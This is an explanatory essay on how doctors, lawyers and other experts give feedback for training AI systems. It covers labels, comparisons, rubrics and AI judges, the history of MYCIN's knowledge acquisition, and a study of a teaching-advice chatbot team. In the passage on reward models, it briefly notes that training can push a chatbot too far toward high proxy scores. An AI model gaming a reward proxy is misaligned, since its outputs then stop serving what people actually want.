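# Feedback from doctors, lawyers and policymakers in building AI systems: why it is hard to use, how to ask for it, and what it costs

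## Who are the experts, and what do builders of AI systems ask of them?

People who build AI systems often need judgements they cannot make themselves. A software engineer can tell whether a program runs, but usually not whether a chest X-ray shows an early tumour or whether a system has given bad advice to a tenant facing eviction. So engineers ask doctors, lawyers, teachers and public officials to look at what a system does and say what is wrong with it. Their answers are called expert feedback, and the methods for drawing out such knowledge are called elicitation.

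Most of these systems today are models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Training automatically adjusts a model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until its outputs come close to what the builders want. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, produces text a fragment at a time. If a lawyer finds that it gets the rule on eviction notices wrong, the builders can't simply correct the line that states the rule, because there is no such line. They have to change the training examples, the definition of a good output or the model itself, and then check the new outputs.

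*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) sorts people by what they know and what they can change. A practitioner, or developer, builds and maintains the model and can alter it. A technical expert, such as a machine-learning engineer or data scientist, comments on the model and knows how engineers build one. A non-technical expert, or domain expert, such as a doctor, social worker or elected official, lacks that knowledge but knows the field where people will use the model. The label "non-technical" is slightly misleading, since a radiologist, for example, works all day with scanners and imaging software.

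Chen and colleagues point out that experts can give some kinds of feedback without knowing anything about the model or its training. In their examples, a radiologist could mark up X-rays one by one or explain in general terms which region of the image matters, and a city official reviewing a model that ranks proposals for public projects could ask that a proposal's chance of funding rise with the population. A tenancy lawyer could read a chatbot's answers to tenants and pick out the ones that would get somebody evicted. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* has recruited housing-law practitioners for a study of AI answers to landlord-tenant questions.

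### Once round the loop

Suppose the tenancy lawyer agrees to help. The practitioner runs thirty questions from tenants through the chatbot and sends over the answers. Beside one of them, the lawyer writes that it tells the tenant to stop paying rent but doesn't mention what the landlord can do in response. The practitioner tries a fix, such as adding more examples of cautious answers or a new standing instruction, then runs the same questions again for the lawyer to review. The fault may be gone, or the chatbot may now hedge so much that no tenant could act on its advice, in which case they repeat the process. Engineers call this process human-in-the-loop, meaning that people's judgements repeatedly shape the model's training, testing or use.

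Projects run the loop at very different scales. For a legal-aid chatbot described in Columbia University's *AICoP*, supervising attorneys review interactions weekly, monthly and quarterly, and a supervisor is called in when a conversation contains certain words, such as a mention of domestic violence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors on conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Staff defined the problem, began to measure it, checked their definitions with outside experts, retrained the model and measured again. Clinicians then reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The models differed in much besides the clinicians' input, so the comparison cannot measure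 how much of the improvement came from their feedback.

Experts can contribute at almost any stage of building an AI system. *A Survey of Domain Knowledge Elicitation in Applied Machine Learning* (2021) covers 28 research papers from 1995 to 2020 and breaks them into 73 acts of elicitation, each with its own purpose and method. Of these, 38% were meant to shape the model's structure and parameters, and 32% to specify the problem, which includes gathering data and choosing how to measure success. Another 22% concerned features, the facts about each case that the model receives as input. Just 8% concerned evaluation, but the survey left out papers in which experts only evaluated a system and nobody meant to use their verdicts to improve it.

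The sample also ends before chatbots became widespread, and they have made judging outputs a large job in its own right. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times by January 2026. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 responses by June.

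### The forms that feedback takes

The simplest form of feedback is a label, which assigns a case to a category, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. Labels suit models that sort cases into categories. A chatbot has no short list of possible outputs, so its builders also need other forms of feedback. How they use each form depends on how they train the language model.

A model first learns to continue a passage by training on an enormous amount of text, but this alone makes it a poor assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model at this stage receives the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies the right name, then runs on into an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the calendar of 2009. Practitioners next train the model on questions paired with good answers, so that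 it learns to reply. An expert can correct an answer or write an ideal one from scratch for the model to imitate, and OpenAI's clinicians did this for mental health questions.

However, an expert's own answer is not always the best one available. OpenAI asked physicians to answer health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared their answers with those from OpenAI's models. The panel rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a May 2026 model, above the physicians' own. If this result holds more widely, doctors help builders more by finding the remaining faults in a model's answers than by writing example answers themselves.

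Ratings and comparisons both rely on an expert's ability to judge answers. In a rating, the expert scores a single answer, say from one to five. In a comparison, the expert chooses the better of two answers and sometimes says by how much. Practitioners mostly train on comparisons, according to Lambert, and one reason they work so well is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred answer may still be wrong. A doctor can pick the less dangerous of two bad replies without endorsing it, and the record of that choice won't include the doctor's reservations unless somebody asks for them.

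No doctor could judge every answer a chatbot produces during training, so practitioners collect many comparisons and train a second model on them to do the judging. This reward model gives any answer a score that estimates how well people would like it. The chatbot then generates several answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and an automatic procedure called reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The experts influence the finished system only through those scores. Lambert warns that the scores are at best a proxy for what people want, and that training can push a chatbot too far toward high scores.

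A written policy states how the model should behave across a whole class of cases. OpenAI's detailed guides to sensitive conversations describe the signs to look for and both ideal and undesired replies, and outside clinicians review the company's definitions and policies. Developers can also use a policy directly in training. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote a list of principles that it calls a constitution. In the method that Lambert describes, a model drafts an answer, receives one of the principles, revises the draft to fit it, and goes on to the next; practitioners then train on the final versions. A model can also choose which of two answers fits a principle better, replacing human comparisons. One sentence from an expert, whether well or badly worded, may therefore affect thousands of training examples, while a label affects only one.

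### Rubrics and AI judges

A rubric, a list of written criteria for scoring an answer, falls between the single verdict and the general policy. Teachers have long marked essays this way. In AI work, a rubric often applies to just one question, and each criterion has a weight. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who threatens to change the locks. The lawyer might award five points if the answer explains that the landlord needs a court order, three if it asks where the tenant lives, and two if it suggests a legal aid office, and subtract four if it advises withholding rent without mentioning the risk.

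*EvoRubrics* (2026) calculates the score by adding the weights of all the criteria that an answer meets and dividing the sum by a normalising total, here the ten points that a perfect answer would earn. An answer that explains the court order and names a legal aid office, but also gives the reckless advice about rent, scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10, or 0.3. Without that advice it would score 0.7.

Writing good criteria takes more organisation than the example suggests. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals divided the work. Two set the scope and principles, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence behind them and two settled disputes. Each criterion had to describe one behaviour that the answer should or should not show, and no medical claim could count twice. In law, such criteria were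 missing until recently. Hagan writes in *Measuring What Matters* that professionals may have had instincts about good and bad answers, but no clear standard existed for judging AI systems by them. Hagan's rubric is an attempt to supply one.

A person can apply a rubric, but usually an AI judge does, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) prints the instructions for a judge that assesses a medical chatbot. The judge receives a conversation and one rubric item, and must score only the chatbot's last reply, strictly against that item, with a whole number and an explanation. If the item contains a phrase like "such as" or "including", the reply need not cover every example listed. So if a physician writes "mentions warning signs such as fever and a stiff neck" and means both, a reply that mentions only one may still pass. *A Survey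 on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that rubrics are written in ordinary language, and that their ambiguities affect the training that relies on them.

Practitioners can use the same score to test whether this month's model does better than last month's. They can also use it in training, in place of the reward model's score, so that reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards answers that meet more of the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on checklists of this kind clearly outperformed training on simple ratings.

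Practitioners use AI judges because human review is slow and expensive (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, 2026). A judge can run continuously and flag the cases that deserve an expert's limited time, but it has the biases and blind spots of the models it assesses. A detailed rubric helps. In *RubricRAG* (2026), several AI judges were better at telling good health answers from bad ones when they had criteria specific to the question than when they had general criteria or none. But writing specific criteria for every question is tedious even for an expert, and practitioners commonly have a language model do it, so an AI judge's use of a rubric is not evidence that a doctor or lawyer helped write it.

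### Does a doctor's feedback differ from an engineer's?

Chen and colleagues argue that feedback from technical experts "might be immediately actionable" because engineers and practitioners are likely to face few barriers to communication. If an engineer reports that the training data contains the same thousand records twice, for example, the practitioner knows to remove the duplicates. The practitioner has to translate feedback from a doctor, lawyer or policymaker into a change to the model, and it is often unclear which change would work.

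In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), attorneys judged some of the chatbots' advice to be poor even where it described the law accurately, because it did not reflect the dangers that current irregularities in the legal system pose to anyone who enters a legal process. To another lawyer, this criticism is clear and serious, but a chatbot's developers can't tell from it whether to add training examples, connect the chatbot to recent news or have it refer users who face these dangers to a lawyer.

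The 2022 paper argues for this difference but does not measure it. It reviews existing research, which the team found by following references from one paper to the next, and offers a scheme for classifying it. It includes no experiment in which engineers and doctors criticise the same model and someone counts how many remarks from each group lead to a change. The wording is suitably cautious ("might", "likely"), and one of the paper's own examples doesn't fit the claim: a lawyer says that a dataset contains too few people from a minority group, which a practitioner can act on about as readily as if a data scientist had said it. Until someone does such a count, it seems safer to assume that the difference may depend less on the speaker's profession than on the kind of remark, with doctors and lawyers making more remarks that need translating before a practitioner can act on them.

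The paper also sets aside reinforcement learning, so it does not cover training on rubrics, where an expert's sentence can be used almost as written. Rubrics remove the need to translate the expert's English into mathematics, but someone still has to make the criteria specific. "Shows sound clinical judgement", for example, gives an AI judge very little to check unless someone describes what sound judgement would look like in the reply to a particular patient.

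A team that depends on such experts therefore has to find out why their feedback is hard to use, and where its meaning gets lost between the expert's remark and the model. It has to decide what to show the experts and how to word the questions, since both affect the answers. It also has to work out how much feedback it can get from people whose time is expensive and who have patients, clients or a city to attend to.

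## What did the builders of early expert systems learn from interviewing doctors?

Getting a doctor's knowledge into a computer was difficult long before chatbots. From 1965, researchers at Stanford University built some of the first expert systems, programs that gave advice in one narrow field by applying rules that specialists had supplied. The best known, MYCIN, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. A doctor typed answers to 50 or 60 questions about a patient, and MYCIN printed a list of likely bacteria and a recommended course of antibiotics.

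MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as separate written rules that a doctor could read and a programmer could change one at a time. Its builders never had to guess, as a chatbot's developers do, which change to the training would produce the behaviour they wanted. They still found the work slow, and they recorded the reasons in unusual detail.

An expert system of this kind had a knowledge base, which held the rules, and an inference engine, a general-purpose program that applied them. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, prints a MYCIN rule about bacteria from a patient's blood. If the bacteria are rod-shaped and gram-negative (they do not keep the violet dye of a standard laboratory test), and the patient's resistance to infection is weak, there is suggestive evidence (0.6 on a scale that ends at 1) that they are *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The engine worked backwards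 from a possible conclusion, such as *Pseudomonas*, by looking for rules that ended in it and checking their conditions. To check a condition, it looked for further rules or printed a question for the physician.

### Why the knowledge had to come from interviews

The group's first expert system, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of molecules. Its earliest version had the atomic weight of carbon written into the program code, so adding a new element meant rewriting the code. Moving such facts into a separate table made them trivial to change, but somebody still had to obtain the knowledge. Buchanan, Feigenbaum and others in the group came to call this step, knowledge acquisition, the bottleneck in building expert systems.

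Textbooks could not supply everything the programs needed. According to Feigenbaum, an expert's working knowledge is mostly good guesses and good practice, and much of it stays private because the expert is unable, rather than unwilling, to share it. The expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". This tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot readily put into words, is hard to collect in an interview. Feigenbaum thought a patient knowledge engineer could uncover it if the two worked through many specific problems. The knowledge engineer questioned the expert and wrote the answers as rules.

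The knowledge engineer knew far less medicine than the doctor. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, points out that the vocabulary a specialist uses with a novice is probably too limited for solving hard cases. The engineer therefore had to learn enough of the field to ask sensible questions, while the specialist learned what the program could do with the answers.

Turning a doctor's knowledge into rules was easier for some tasks than others. PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, needed only 55 rules. Engineers got these from a lung specialist in under 50 hours of contact, adding rules as they worked through 100 chosen cases. The specialist was sometimes surprised, and sometimes frustrated, when the program reached a wrong diagnosis that followed logically from the rules so far. On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses matched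 the experts' about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how exact a match the team required. PUFF was relatively easy to build because an instrument supplied most of its data, the range of diagnoses was small, and the team could reuse MYCIN's inference engine.

### Writing a rule and testing it

In the 1974 version of MYCIN, a knowledge engineer added a rule by typing it in something close to English. *Knowledge Engineering* gives an example in which the user typed four conditions: the organism is a gram-negative rod, it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), it came from the blood, and the physician thinks it entered through the gut. The user then typed the conclusion, that the organism is probably a *Bacteroides*. The program asked for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the user typed 9. MYCIN translated the rule into its internal code and back into English, then printed the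 result for approval. The printed version had five conditions, because the program stored "gram-negative rod" as two facts, the stain and the shape, and it gave the certainty as "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)".

Restating the rule caught misreadings, but it could not show whether the rule was good medicine or how it would behave alongside all the others. For that the team followed a cycle of six steps:

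1. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to check that they still come out right.
4. If an old case has gone wrong, the engineer discusses it with the expert and they return to step 1.
5. The expert tries the program on new cases until a problem appears.
6. If a substantial number of cases go through without a problem, they stop; otherwise they return to step 1.

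The team kept a library of old cases because a rule that corrects one patient's diagnosis can make another's wrong. They ran the cases overnight and recorded every difference in the advice. They also counted how often each rule took effect. Some rules never did, and the team could not tell from the count alone whether a rule contained a copying error or described a situation too rare to appear among the test cases. The builders left the rules for rare situations alone, because much of an expert's skill lies in rules like these.

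In the early years, the engineers spent much of their time on work outside this cycle. They rewrote the program to handle new kinds of knowledge, and they spent long hours with the specialists trying to understand how these doctors thought about infection as a whole.

### Two assumptions about what doctors needed to know

The builders expected that a specialist could write a new rule without looking at the existing ones or learning how the program would use it. They learned from experience that they had to qualify both assumptions, largely because of the certainty numbers, which they called certainty factors.

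A doctor asked how strongly a finding supports a diagnosis has little to go on. It is easier to compare the finding with the evidence in existing rules and say, for example, that it is about as strong as the evidence in a rule with a certainty of 0.8 and much stronger than the evidence in a rule with 0.2. Some experts therefore wanted to see similar rules before they chose a number.

Doctors sometimes also needed to know the program's arithmetic. MYCIN combined two positive certainties *x* and *y* as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so two rules that each gave a certainty of 0.1 for the same bacterium together gave 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. But the program disregarded any conclusion unless its certainty exceeded 0.2. It would therefore ignore the bacterium if only those two rules applied, but consider it if a third rule of the same strength raised the total to 0.271. A doctor who didn't know about the cut-off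 could not predict how a rule with a certainty of 0.1 would affect the program's conclusions.

Victor Yu, the physician who was writing the meningitis rules, did know, and worked out a scale of small numbers to suit it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter from the project, reprints the emails that followed in February and March 1976. Bill Clancey, then a student, worried that the formula did not always combine small clues correctly, and made up an example about the weather. One rule gives 0.1 for rain if the forecast puts the chance at 20%, another gives 0.1 if there are many clouds, and a third gives −0.9 if it is summer. MYCIN's method at the time combined the positive evidence into 0.19 and subtracted 0.9, which left −0.71, strong evidence against rain. Clancey's judgement for a cloudy summer day with that forecast was +0.5, because clouds are stronger evidence of rain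 in a season when they are rare. Someone who wrote these rules one at a time could easily miss the problem.

Jan Aikins, a colleague, asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system. Yu replied that adding a rule had always been easy but justifying it had not, and that the doctor would do better with definite reference points for the numbers.

The numbers also combined how likely a bacterium was with how dangerous it would be to miss. *Pseudomonas* in a burned patient received extra weight because of the danger. The builders could have asked for the two judgements separately, but *Major Lessons from This Work*, the project's closing chapter, says that this would have required more precision than the infection specialists were willing or able to give.

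Much of the precision they did ask for turned out to be unnecessary. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, MYCIN recommended the same treatment in all ten. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, its list of bacteria changed in nine cases, but its treatment changed in just three. One drug often covers several bacteria, so the result might not hold in fields where every diagnosis needs its own treatment. At least for MYCIN, four or five levels of certainty would have been enough, and the doctors could have spent more of their time on missing rules.

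### TEIRESIAS and the failing case

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program meant to let a doctor correct MYCIN without a programmer's help. Davis started from the idea that general questions are hard to answer. A doctor who is asked what a program should know about a patient has to survey a whole specialty. The doctor can much more easily look at one case the program got wrong, with all the facts and rules it used, and say what it was missing.

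In Davis's demonstration, MYCIN has named two bacteria as the likely causes of a blood infection. The expert says one of them, *Pseudomonas*, is wrong and two others are missing. TEIRESIAS prints the rule behind the mistake, which applies only when the organism's broader family is unknown. The expert says MYCIN should have been able to work out the family, and names it. TEIRESIAS then prints two rules that could have identified the family and marks the condition on which each failed. The expert confirms that both rules are correct and that neither fits this patient. A rule must therefore be missing, so TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for one that would identify the family in this case.

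The expert types two conditions, TEIRESIAS misreads them as four, and the expert corrects the mistake in a few exchanges. TEIRESIAS then reports that similar rules usually mention where the organism entered the body, and offers to add that. It also prompts the expert for the reason behind the change, because MYCIN's experts had occasionally been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make no sense. When it reruns the case, all three errors are gone.

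The output is genuine, but Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule, and he played the part of the expert. The project's infection specialists never used the complete program routinely. The main evidence for Davis's idea is therefore that the builders came to a similar view over several years of experience. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that an expert can criticise a knowledge base more easily through specific cases than in the abstract. Neither account includes a trial comparing doctors who answered the general question with doctors who worked from a failing case.

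TEIRESIAS was also designed on the assumption that MYCIN's vocabulary and way of reasoning were sound and that only some knowledge was missing. It could not help at the start of a project, when the expert and engineer have to decide which concepts the program will use. The builders considered this the hardest part. They also noticed that experts seemed to have less time to give as a subject grew more complex, so they still needed knowledge engineers to translate the experts' knowledge for the program.

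### A structural engineer and a medical student

Chen and colleagues suggest that engineers give more usable feedback than doctors. The Stanford group built a system for each profession using the same tool, EMYCIN, which was MYCIN without its medical rules. *Experience Using EMYCIN* (Bennett and Engelmore, 1981) describes both systems. SACON advised engineers on how to set up MARC, a program that simulates how structures such as aircraft wings behave under load. CLOT advised physicians on whether a patient had a bleeding disorder and, if so, which type.

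The two kinds of knowledge produced rules that differed in certainty. SACON made cautious estimates of the worst stresses a structure would face, so its rules could give definite conclusions. Under one rule, if the stress on a metal part is above a certain level, the load repeats between 1,000 and 10,000 times, and the engineer can tolerate some error in the analysis, then metal fatigue is definitely among the effects to expect. CLOT had to weigh clues, such as whether a bleed began at once or after a delay and whether it seemed out of proportion, and each clue made a disorder only more or less certain.

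| | SACON | CLOT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the knowledge | An expert on MARC | A third-year medical student |
| Rules | 170 | 63 |
| Certainty factors | Not used | Used |
| Effort | Two person-months from the expert, and about two more to enter and test the rules | About 60 person-hours over three days |
| Average time per rule | About four hours | About one hour |

By these figures, the medical rules took a quarter of the time, but this is very weak evidence that doctors are an easier source than engineers. EMYCIN had improved a good deal between the two projects and did much of the checking itself by the time of CLOT. CLOT was also a prototype for exploring the early stages of the work, and no established physician had refined its rules. Teams deal with the obscure cases during refinement, so CLOT may have stopped before the slow part. The two totals also cover different activities, since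 SACON's leaves out meetings and the time spent formulating the problem, while CLOT's includes a day of discussing medical concepts.

SACON's expert was also the wrong kind of engineer for this comparison. Chen and colleagues mean engineers who know how to build a model, but this one knew about structures and simulation software, and was probably as unfamiliar with expert systems as any doctor. Bennett and Engelmore describe the same clumsy start for such projects in general, with experts who have never had to spell out what they know and system builders who don't know the subject.

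The SACON team made its best progress when the knowledge engineer pretended to be the program. The engineer named something the program would have to establish, asked the expert for a rule that would establish it, and then did the same for each of that rule's conditions. This taught the expert how the program worked, and he went on to produce more rules. Practice with the program may therefore matter more than the expert's profession, though one project is weak evidence for that too.

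### What the interviews left out

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, studied the knowledge engineers who conducted the interviews. Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, reported pitfalls in how the engineers conducted interviews and in the ideas they brought to them. Buchanan had helped to build MYCIN, so this criticism came partly from inside the field.

In later work, Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay Roy wrote for a university course, summarises Forsythe's conclusions. The engineers thought of knowledge as something straightforward that experts have and novices lack, and that reasoning applies through formal rules. They usually interviewed a single expert and took the answers to represent the whole field. In Forsythe's view, this left out tacit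 knowledge, common sense, and what people know only collectively, through the way their workplace runs. Social scientists also watch people at work and compare what they do with what they say they do. Suppose a specialist says that the choice of antibiotic depends on the laboratory report. An observer might notice that the specialist first phones the laboratory to ask whether the sample looked contaminated, a step so routine that the specialist never mentioned it in the interview.

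In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe connects such omissions with a known failing of expert systems. A program would do well within its specialty but fail abruptly just outside it, which people in the field called falling off the knowledge cliff. Forsythe argued that this problem, which system builders regarded as purely technical, came partly from their unspoken assumptions about what counts as work. In her account, those assumptions affected what they recorded of the experts' work and left the knowledge bases incomplete.

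The builders knew that their systems could fail abruptly at the limits of their knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that systems like MYCIN often contained no description of those limits. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told MYCIN, as a prank, that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient, and the program accepted it. An infection specialist would hardly think to mention in an interview that men do not have amniotic fluid.

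Fleck responded to Forsythe in *Knowing Engineers?*, and Forsythe replied. Her collected essays include both pieces. Roy separately objects that the engineers' narrow idea of knowledge as rules probably came from their tools, which could store only rules. Other researchers in artificial intelligence were openly discussing what any such way of storing knowledge leaves out.

The Stanford group's writings support part of this defence. Feigenbaum described unspoken expertise in 1977, before Forsythe's 1993 article, and working through cases was a way to draw it out. But the experts judged those cases at a computer terminal, away from the wards. The team planned to test MYCIN in a hospital but never did. They stopped work on its infection rules in 1978, although in an early evaluation most of a panel of experts had rated its decisions at least as good as their own in 90% of cases.

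*Major Lessons from This Work* lists several obstacles, including the amount of typing and the need to re-enter results that other computers in the same building already held. A few days of watching doctors at work would probably have revealed both. That supports Forsythe's case for observation, but these faults in how the program fitted into a hospital do not show that its medical rules were incomplete.

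### From rules to examples

Experts can often apply a rule they cannot state, so one alternative to interviewing them is to collect examples with known answers and have a program look for the pattern. The Stanford group tried this in chemistry in the 1970s. Feigenbaum describes their program, Meta-DENDRAL, which searched for rules about how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument chemists use to identify them. It began with measurements of known molecules and interpreted each data point as a possible break. It then generated candidate rules, from very general to more specific, and refined or merged them using the evidence for and against them. In some tests it recreated rules the team had earlier obtained from chemists. For one family of complex molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out, it found new rules that experts judged excellent.

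MYCIN's builders lacked the resources to try the same with infections, but they saw the appeal of learning from hospital records. *Knowledge Engineering* notes that a team might even be able to skip the difficult first stage of agreeing on concepts, if the terms in the records were good enough for the problem.

As machine learning replaced hand-written rules, much of the expert's work changed from explaining decisions to supplying them. A radiologist who might once have spent weeks describing tumours to a knowledge engineer could instead label thousands of scans, from which a model would learn the pattern. The model can therefore learn from knowledge that the radiologist could never have put into words. But the labels don't include reasons, and when the model makes a mistake, the radiologist has no rule to read and correct, as experts did with TEIRESIAS. Someone also still has to choose the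 categories. If the form offers only "tumour" and "no tumour", a radiologist who suspects an old scar has to tick "no tumour", and the suspected scar is not recorded for the model to learn from.

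## What goes wrong when developers and experts work together today?

A radiologist who labels scans may never meet the people training the model. Chatbot developers have a harder time working apart from experts, because they have to learn from them what a good answer looks like. Szymanski and colleagues followed one small team doing this work from June to August 2025.

The team, at a private university in the United States, was building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise university lecturers on their teaching. Its experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre who already gave such advice in person. The three developers were a project manager who specialised in user experience, a technical lead and a software engineer. A scholar of teaching at the centre set the project's goals. The lead researcher joined the team for 12 weeks, spent 70.8 hours observing it and read its messages.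 Towards the end she interviewed the three developers, the scholar and some of the experts.

Observing one team at one university cannot show how common a problem is. But the researcher saw decisions as the team made them, including small ones the developers might not have thought to mention in a survey a year later.

### How 130 conversations became 1,000

The developers wanted examples of real consultations, both to train the chatbot and to compare it with. The centre held consultations every day, so they planned to record some. They then learned that recording might change what people said, or put lecturers off coming at all. Lecturers sometimes bring consultants problems that could damage their careers, and the service depends on their trust. Recording would also have given the centre extra work, such as collecting consent, for no direct benefit. The project manager decided not to push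 for it.

Next the team staged and recorded a few consultations, but had time to recruit only four participants. The transcripts were full of hesitations and one-word replies that took a lot of editing to remove. People also speak to a consultant differently from how they type to a chatbot, so even the edited transcripts were a poor model of a chatbot conversation.

The third attempt worked better. The developers built a chatbot that played the lecturer, describing a teaching problem and asking follow-up questions, and a consultant typed the advice. The team paid eighteen experts by the hour to do this whenever it suited them, and they produced more than 130 dialogues, or about seven each.

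But the work was dull. One consultant could manage only two or three conversations in a 15- to 20-minute sitting before the problems began to repeat, and then looked for unusual ones to stay interested. The consultant thought speaking instead of typing would make it easier to keep going. An AI judge the team had used earlier to check the simulator had rated the simulated lecturers good to excellent on criteria that included the breadth of their concerns. If the team had also asked one consultant to try the simulator for an afternoon, they would probably have discovered the repetition.

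The 130 dialogues were useful for evaluation but too few and too similar to train on, so the team generated synthetic dialogues with the same structure and tone until it had 1,000. It had no time to check these directly and assessed only the trained chatbot's output. If the generator had misunderstood a piece of advice, the mistake could have appeared in dozens of training examples without any consultant seeing it. The team had no step that would have caught this, though Szymanski and colleagues don't report that it happened.

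### Confusion over the criteria

The developers also needed a way to tell whether the chatbot's advice was good. They planned to have an AI judge score it against written criteria, and they drafted a first set from online guides to good practice, but these criteria were generic. The project manager guessed that criteria written without experts would get the team to six out of ten, and that experts could raise this to nine.

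They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts heard how the AI judge worked, edited the draft criteria, compared some of the chatbot's answers with the judge's scores, and finally tried the chatbot themselves.

Several of the experts lost track of their task, which was to improve the AI judge's criteria, and kept drifting back to what they wanted from the chatbot. One said it took a while "to figure out what we were actually doing". For many of them, it was also their first design session of this kind. Their confusion may have had less to do with AI than it seems, because an experienced teacher who has to improve a marking scheme by reading essays will also be tempted to mark the essays.

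Time was also short. One expert wanted to see the criteria beforehand, because relating them to real consulting work took longer than the session allowed. Another wanted to edit the wording and immediately see how the judge's scores changed. The team had no tool for this, so when the experts disagreed with a score, they had to guess which words were responsible, and they made mostly small edits.

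The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. For each conversation, an expert had to read the whole exchange, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating. They reasoned that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They may have been right, but four and a half hours of workshops is little time to learn how experts in another field make judgments.

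The developers' decision to take over the rating also affected later steps. They adjusted the AI judge's instructions until its results came closer to the human assessments, which now included their own. They also looked for criteria that separated their chatbot from a standard GPT model, and the technical lead suspected that a criterion on which nearly every answer scored perfectly was unimportant. Treating such a criterion as unimportant makes sense for comparing two models but is risky as a general rule. If both chatbots always warn a lecturer not to share a student's medical details, checking for that warning cannot separate them, but a consultant would still want to know if a later version stopped giving it.

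### Why the consultants took part, and what worried them

Money, available time and curiosity all influenced the consultants' decision to help. One expected to recommend the tool to lecturers and thought it would be more credible coming from colleagues they knew than from "some company somewhere". Another was a self-described AI sceptic who was glad to be included for that reason. The scholar who led the project for the centre was reluctant at first and found it more work than expected, but felt after the sessions that the time had been well spent.

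The experts also trusted the university, and told the researcher they would have been less comfortable contributing to a commercial project. They all worked for the same institution, so their answers can't show how a doctor feels about training a company's chatbot. But the answers suggest that a company may have to earn some of the goodwill this team had from the start.

Even here, one consultant was uneasy about typing years of "tips and tricks" into the simulator for a system that might replace the consultant. Most of the others doubted that a chatbot could do their job, since much of their work is keeping confidences and helping people who feel exposed. But once their advice was in the training data, they had little control over it. Suppose a consultant has a particular way of helping a lecturer whose class has stopped turning up. The consultant types it into one dialogue, the team generates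 several imitations, and the chatbot learns from those. It would then be very hard to tell which part of the chatbot's behaviour came from that consultant, let alone remove it.

Szymanski and colleagues note that the project used the data only in approved ways. They recommend that consent forms specify whether contributions will be used for training, evaluation or the finished product, and that teams consider agreements limiting reuse, along with credit or even authorship for the experts. They did not test whether any of these measures would reassure people.

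Experts may also withhold or obscure what they know because they expect to lose power or be replaced. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, 2024) cites earlier research on this, including Forsythe's. A developer would find it hard to tell withheld knowledge from tacit knowledge, because the expert's explanation leaves something out in both cases.

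### Experts as suppliers of data

The worry about "tips and tricks" is part of a wider complaint that developers use only a small part of what an expert can do. Researchers call this deskilling, though the word usually means that workers lose skills because a machine has taken over the interesting part of the job.

For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022), published before ChatGPT appeared, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed 68 developers who were building AI for places with few resources. Experts such as farmers and radiologists helped to collect the data, and the developers treated them as data collectors, giving them standardised, repeatable tasks. When the data turned out badly, the developers blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to improve the data by disciplining them. The paper argues that developers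 should bring experts in as full partners who help to create both the datasets and the models.

These are the developers' own accounts, so they are good evidence of how developers saw the experts, but they don't establish whether the experts were careless. Standardised tasks also have advantages. A model that sorts scans needs thousands of consistent labels, and a radiologist with an hour to spare may prefer labelling to a planning meeting. But these tasks become a problem when the expert knows that the labels themselves are wrong and has no way to say so.

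A review of published research suggests that experts often had a narrow role. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, examined 112 papers on building machine-learning systems that used terms such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in their titles. They counted 84 instances in which experts supplied data or explained facts about their field, and 22 in which they advised on the wider problem or helped design the system. Experts helped decide what the model should predict and what it was for in only four instances. They contributed to more than one phase of the work in only 18 papers.

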